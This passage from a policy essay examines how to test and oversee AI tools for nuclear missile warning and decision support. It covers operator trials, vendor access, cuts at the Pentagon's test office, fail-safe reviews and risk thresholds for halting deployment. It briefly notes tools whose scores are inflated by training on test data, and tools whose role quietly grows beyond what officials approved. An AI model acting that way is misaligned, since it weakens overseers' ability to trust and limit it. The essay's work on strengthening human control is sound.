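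The Air Force removed several commanders at Malmstrom and made the monthly tests pass or fail. That reduces the pressure for perfection, but a pass doesn't show designers where people go wrong. Software trials need detailed results that stay out of personnel files. One model is American civil aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

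Confidentiality is harder to provide in a small service. If five crews take part, anyone with the roster can work out who was on duty when a launch was missed, so testers may have to release only combined results. They also need an exception to confidentiality for an operator who turns out to be unsafe on a real shift. Unless the exception is narrow and participants know about it before they start, they will assume that every mistake will count against them.

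### Clearances and vendors

Independent evaluators of a nuclear warning tool need security clearances, permission to see the particular programme, and a secure room. People who have all three often work for the military or its contractors, so there are few truly independent evaluators. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that even the Pentagon's own operational test office lost secure workspace in a reorganisation, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes.

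Vendors can also restrict access to their models. If a company keeps its model's weights and training data to itself, testers can only submit inputs and examine outputs. They can't check whether the test events were also in the training data, in which case the score would be too high. They also can't retrain the model on balanced data to trace the source of a bias. If the model runs on the company's computers, testers may not know whether it has changed since they last tested it.

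Moving the model onto an isolated military network solves the last problem but can make it harder to monitor and retrain the model. The National Academies point out that many commercial systems for these tasks assume a constant, fast connection, often to a commercial cloud. A company's good record with connected customers may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on an isolated network.

Contracts could address some of these barriers. The government could require a frozen copy of each release, full logs, advance notice of changes and the right to share test results between agencies. It would have to ask for these terms before choosing a vendor, since a company has little reason to agree once crews depend on its product.

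Without such access, officials have to trust the seller. In a survey the Institute for Security and Technology ran between April and July 2026, national security practitioners complained of chronic underinvestment in testing, a lack of independent evaluation, and the absence of a reliable way to benchmark the most advanced models. The resulting report, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, concludes that the government must take claims about capability "on faith rather than measurement".

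The 111 respondents were experienced, and many were serving in the US government, according to a researcher who worked on the survey (Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). They were not a random sample, and the survey covered AI in national security generally, so it is evidence of informed concern but does not measure how well anyone tests nuclear software. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the work. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, make the connection to nuclear command, writing that policy has kept AI out of launch decisions while the military integrates it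 into sensing, warning and decision support.

### Scarce expertise

More access would help only if testers knew how to use it. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI in its major programmes. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The examples of AI the committee knew of, such as the image analysis project Maven, had mostly been added to larger programmes already in service, outside the normal process.

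Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, or for comparing it with a change that needed no AI. Without such guidance, testers could measure a crew's performance but would have no standard for deciding whether it was good enough. The workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may have existed.

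Even good testers often join programs late. GAO found in a December 2025 report that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not call for involving testers early. By August 2026, the Pentagon had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

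### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, at least temporarily. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

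The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff beforehand. Warren and Norcross cite a GAO count of 126 authorised civilian posts. On those figures, the reduction to 30 was somewhere between 63 and 76 percent. GAO also published a breakdown by team, which starts from 89 posts and shows a partial recovery:

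| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January the office was about half its former size, which matches Khlaaf's description. The space and strategic team, the natural choice to oversee a missile-warning tool, had recovered more than most. But filling a post does not guarantee the right expertise, because someone who learned the job on satellites may know little about neural networks or automation bias.

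The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were roughly three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, almost six immediately afterwards and, if the number of programmes stayed the same, four by January. These averages are crude because they include administrative staff and leave out military personnel, but they suggest why the remaining officers told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

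Those officers also said that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an obvious interest in a larger office, though, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The break in contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide timely, rigorous and independent evaluations.

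The loss of staff coincided with pressure to deliver weapons faster. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes bypass some traditional steps, and in fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of them. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Some of its officers feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational tests.

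GAO also asks whether Congress needs to state explicitly that the office should oversee fast-track and classified programmes. A software tool for nuclear warning could fall into both groups. If the office did not oversee it, the services' own test agencies could still run trials, but they belong to the organisations that want the tool.

On 30 July 2026 the office made its work harder for outsiders to find by removing links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called the removal a "proactive measure" for operational security. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site in mid-August and published its own links to them (POGO (2026)). All the reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version. They probably reveal little about nuclear warning, but they show whether the military tested its other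 systems with typical users, and what went wrong.

Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In their August letter, Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and that, as of May, it had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. In June the office was still working out how many staff its workload required.

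## Whether testing can justify use

Even if a missile-warning tool got past all these barriers, and ordinary crews made fewer mistakes with it in a well-run trial, officials could accept that result and still disagree about installing the tool. Some specialists would allow well-tested software in limited roles. Others think no test can reproduce nuclear command in a real crisis, so precaution should come first. Still others would keep AI out of certain functions whatever the results. Many people hold more than one of these views, depending on the function.

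### Tested support in limited roles

The case for using AI starts with how little time leaders have to decide. The United States keeps the option of launching its missiles on warning, before incoming ones can destroy them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that leaders could have less than 20 minutes to decide, and argues that better detection could help them assess a threat and avoid close calls. An older paper on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, rates decision support as relatively low risk and probably stabilising, but recommends more research.

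Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the clearest account of a suitably limited role for AI. It lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Predicting when parts will fail is a safer example, and recommending courses of action is a riskier one. The middle column of the table below applies the same conditions to a warning tool.

| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Labelling missile tracks | Recommending a response |
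|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Yes | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most | Often not |
| Testers can check answers against known facts | Yes | For harmless events, but not for attacks | No |
| Users can manage without the tool | Yes | If they keep practising | If they keep practising |
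| Something independent can limit the damage | Yes | Partly, through a second sensor | Not once missiles are in flight |

Missile warning meets Lin's conditions fairly poorly, although it may be where help would be most valuable. Lin says that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but also that the conditions have no common scale, so simply counting them could mislead. For example, a tool that met five of them would still be a poor candidate if its failure could start a war.

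### Precaution

Shanahan (2025) makes the fullest precautionary argument, in the *Arms Control Today* article "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control". As the former head of the Pentagon's AI center, Shanahan is hardly hostile to military AI.

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could. Shanahan argues that no current model or simulation can capture all of this during a real crisis, which makes exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient". Small errors could compound as they pass from one AI model to another. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped a report if the software ran in an intelligence office outside nuclear command. Shanahan would apply the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to take a potentially catastrophic risk.

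This is a strong objection to inferring from a successful product trial that the whole system is safe. It is less useful for deciding about a particular tool, because no simulation captures NC3 without AI either. Shanahan also warns that dismissing machines in favour of gut instinct can be "equally calamitous", so precaution can't just mean refusing every change.

One of his proposals is easy to test. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, a rule that might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship sooner. During an exercise, testers could ask each officer which statements in a briefing came from AI and compare the answers with the software's logs. If officers identified only half of the AI-generated statements, the disclosure rule would not be working.

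### Functions closed to AI

Hardly anyone proposes letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan would permanently reserve that decision for people because he thinks machines can't replicate moral judgement or common sense. Lin writes that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in the decision. Objections of this kind would remain even if the software made no errors in testing.

Other objections are practical, and better evidence could in principle overcome them. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says states should avoid automated retaliation, but it would ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons only until the technology is better understood and proven. Nobel laureates joined the debate in July 2026 with the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing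 AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the participants want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The word "reckless" alone doesn't settle whether good test results would make integration acceptable.

It is harder to decide whether any part of decision support should be closed to machine learning. Lin points out that governments have pledged to keep a human in the loop without specifying whether the loop includes assessing warnings or recommending targets. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

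A government could go further and forbid software to recommend nuclear options at all. With a ban, nobody could weaken the rule by lowering a pass mark in a crisis. But the ban would have to define what counts as a recommendation, which is hard because even a program that only sorts a list of options puts one at the top. A ban that also covered warning software could exclude a tool that would have caught a false alarm. Other states couldn't easily check compliance because, as Lin notes, inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running.

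### Perfection, or today's crews and software

Shanahan describes the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations as "absolute". The existing warning system failed to meet that standard in 1979 and twice in 1980, so a government that applied it consistently would have to switch that system off. It is fairer to compare machine learning decision support with today's crews and software.

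People also made these mistakes before AI. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A fair trial would therefore count unsupported claims in reports written with the software and in reports written without it.

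Lin uses the 1979 training tape to argue that AI could do worse than people. He thinks software that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported the simulated attack as real, because a realistic tape contains everything that sensors would detect in an attack. A tool connected only to NORAD's computers would probably have made that mistake, but one that also received the direct satellite and radar feeds that reassured officers elsewhere might have detected the contradiction within seconds.

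Even a fair comparison has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the present system produces a serious false warning once in 20 years. A new tool is equally likely to be excellent, with one in 200 years, or poor, with one in five. The average rate is

(1/200 + 1/5) / 2 ≈ 0.10 a year

That is about twice the present rate, even though the tool has a 50% chance of being ten times better. Precaution is reasonable here, but so is more testing, because a trial showing that the poor case is unlikely would reverse the conclusion.

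Officials should also compare the tool with changes that need no AI. Lin observes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have no need to launch on warning, though he takes no position on whether to scrap such missiles. Scrapping them could give a president far more time to decide than faster software would.

### Whether leaders use the time, and whether roles stay limited

Saving time helps only if people use it to think. Kimball argues in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that faster processing allows a faster pace of operations, which may endanger human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. Conventional operations in the 2026 war with Iran offer some support for this. According to Keating, the command software Maven enabled a barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day,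 including the school in Minab. Commanders seem to have used the speed to strike more targets. Palantir, Maven's maker, later upgraded the software to re-check the underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations.

Missile warning is different because the enemy determines how many launches there are to assess, and the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. If software confirms a launch two minutes sooner, the President could have two more minutes to decide, staff could use the time for another conference, or the President could decide two minutes earlier. Testers could give former officials the same evidence at different times, then record whether those who received it early asked for another source or just answered sooner.

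Maven also suggests that a limited role may not stay limited. It began in 2017 as a project for analysing images, and Keating notes that people now call its successor the Pentagon's "everything app". The Arms Control Association quotes the head of Strategic Command as stating in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. The command's duties also include global strike and electromagnetic operations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, so the statement doesn't show that AI has entered the warning chain. But it is too broad for outsiders to check whether a particular role has stayed limited.

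A tool's role can also grow without anyone changing the software. Crews might come to treat a label meant for ordering tracks as their main reason for reporting one. A warning service could check for this by switching off the tool without notice in a simulator. If crews could no longer do the job, the tool's role would have grown beyond the limited one that officials approved.

### The charge of false reassurance

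In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They argue that people use it to make AI systems sound safe without showing what the human contributes. Their examples are mostly civilian. They cite Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

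The clearest military example comes from Gaza. Keating cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. If reviewers approve every output, review does not reduce the error rate.

Lin describes a nuclear equivalent in which a fully automated chain ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. He calls the leader's presence "hardly reassuring" because the leader has only the information the software supplied.

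Human-in-the-loop testing partly answers this charge, because it measures the human checking that is only assumed in a policy. Wilson and colleagues themselves tell readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. Saying that a trained officer reviews every alert does not answer either question. A result such as "Crews on night shift caught 14 of 20 wrong alerts from the current version" is a much better answer, although it sounds worse because six errors got through and, with so few trials, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent.

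The reply fails if officials report the result only as "tested with operators". The West Point cadets switched their answers more often when researchers described an adviser as well tested, even though it was no more reliable. Any claim of testing that reaches crews and commanders should therefore include the measured miss rate, the test conditions and the software version. They also need to know whose checking the trial measured, because a good result for a warning crew is no evidence that a president would question the crew's report.

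### Fail-safe reviews

An early use of "fail-safe" concerned forces already on their way to attack. A policy brief by the European Leadership Network (2025) quotes a US Air Force chief of staff on a plan to launch the alert force with assurance that it would not continue to its targets "unless specifically instructed to do so". If the instruction never arrived, the mission would end safely. The term now covers many safeguards against accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use, including coded locks and the two-person rule.

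A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of these safeguards. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead one. China-US Focus reports that her panel suggested coded controls for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Congress required another review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that review's remit included warning systems and NC3 as well as the weapons. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* records that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

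In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, informed by AI expertise, in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, assumptions that may no longer hold.

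Such a review could find problems that no product test would reveal. Suppose one tool labels satellite tracks, another summarises intelligence, and each passes its own trial. A review panel tracing the data might discover that the second tool uses the first one's labels, so a commander could mistake one source for two that agree. The panel could also ask questions that a product test does not cover, such as why leaders have so little time, whether money for the tool would do more good if spent on another radar, and who can turn the software off.

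Each state can review its own forces without a treaty, but rivals get no proof that the review was thorough. NTI has discussed the idea with officials and experts from countries including China, India and Pakistan. The two American reviews were about thirty years apart, while AI models can change every month, so the panel would need to repeat its review often, or at least set conditions that trigger a new one.

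Reviewers could also become dependent on AI. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) discusses this danger in civil nuclear regulation. Reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement may not notice that the way they review is gradually changing. A fail-safe panel should therefore write down its own conclusions before it asks software to look for gaps.

### Results that should stop deployment

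Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit on risk. They argue that without one, promises of human control offer little more than "an illusion of safety". They base the idea on a benchmark the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set by 1986, of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. If a planned combination of systems exceeded that limit, its owners would have to change it.

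Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. In this invented case, software produces one false threat a year:

| Step | Chance that the error continues |
|---|---|
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Operators then fail to catch it | 1 in 10 |
| Leaders then launch because of it | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these figures gives one accidental launch in a million years, which is ten times the allowed rate. To meet the limit, the operators would have to miss only one error in 100 instead of one in ten. The multiplication is valid only if each figure applies to errors that got past the earlier steps, and those errors may be unusually convincing.

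A trial with crews could estimate the second figure, but nobody can measure the third. Officials could avoid this problem by asking only whether a tool raises or lowers the total, since the third figure cancels out if it is the same with and without the tool. But it may differ, because leaders might believe a warning more readily when AI supports it. Saltini and Pan accept that this method handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

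Few advocates of any of these positions say exactly which results should stop a deployment. Their arguments seem to imply something like this:

| What testers find | Tested support in limited roles | Precaution | Functions closed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews miss more attacks with the tool than without it | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Crews do better overall but rarely catch the tool's errors | Redesign it or narrow its role | Stop | Stop if the function is closed |
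| Two tools pass separately but repeat each other's error in an exercise | Stop using them together | Stop both until engineers understand why | Stop if the function is closed |
| Nobody can tell which reports used AI | Stop until staff can trace it | Stop | Stop, because no one can enforce the ban |
| A tool that passed every test starts recommending strikes | Withdraw it from the new role until tested | Stop | Stop permanently if that function is closed |

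Stopping also requires someone with the authority to order it. The head of Strategic Command is responsible for NC3 and could probably act fastest, but the command is also the customer. The Air Force Safety Center offers a better precedent, since it can refuse to certify software for nuclear weapons even when commanders want it. A fail-safe panel can only advise, but Congress could create a power like the Safety Center's for warning tools or withhold money until a trial meets a set standard. Section 1638 states a policy but does not set that standard.

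No outside body could make a nuclear-armed state withdraw a tool. Kimball writes that the principle of human control has no agreed accountability mechanisms, and he wants regular reports from military officials and independent audits. These measures would help between crises. During a crisis, the senior officer on shift would need prior permission to switch the tool off and a crew that had recently practised working without it.
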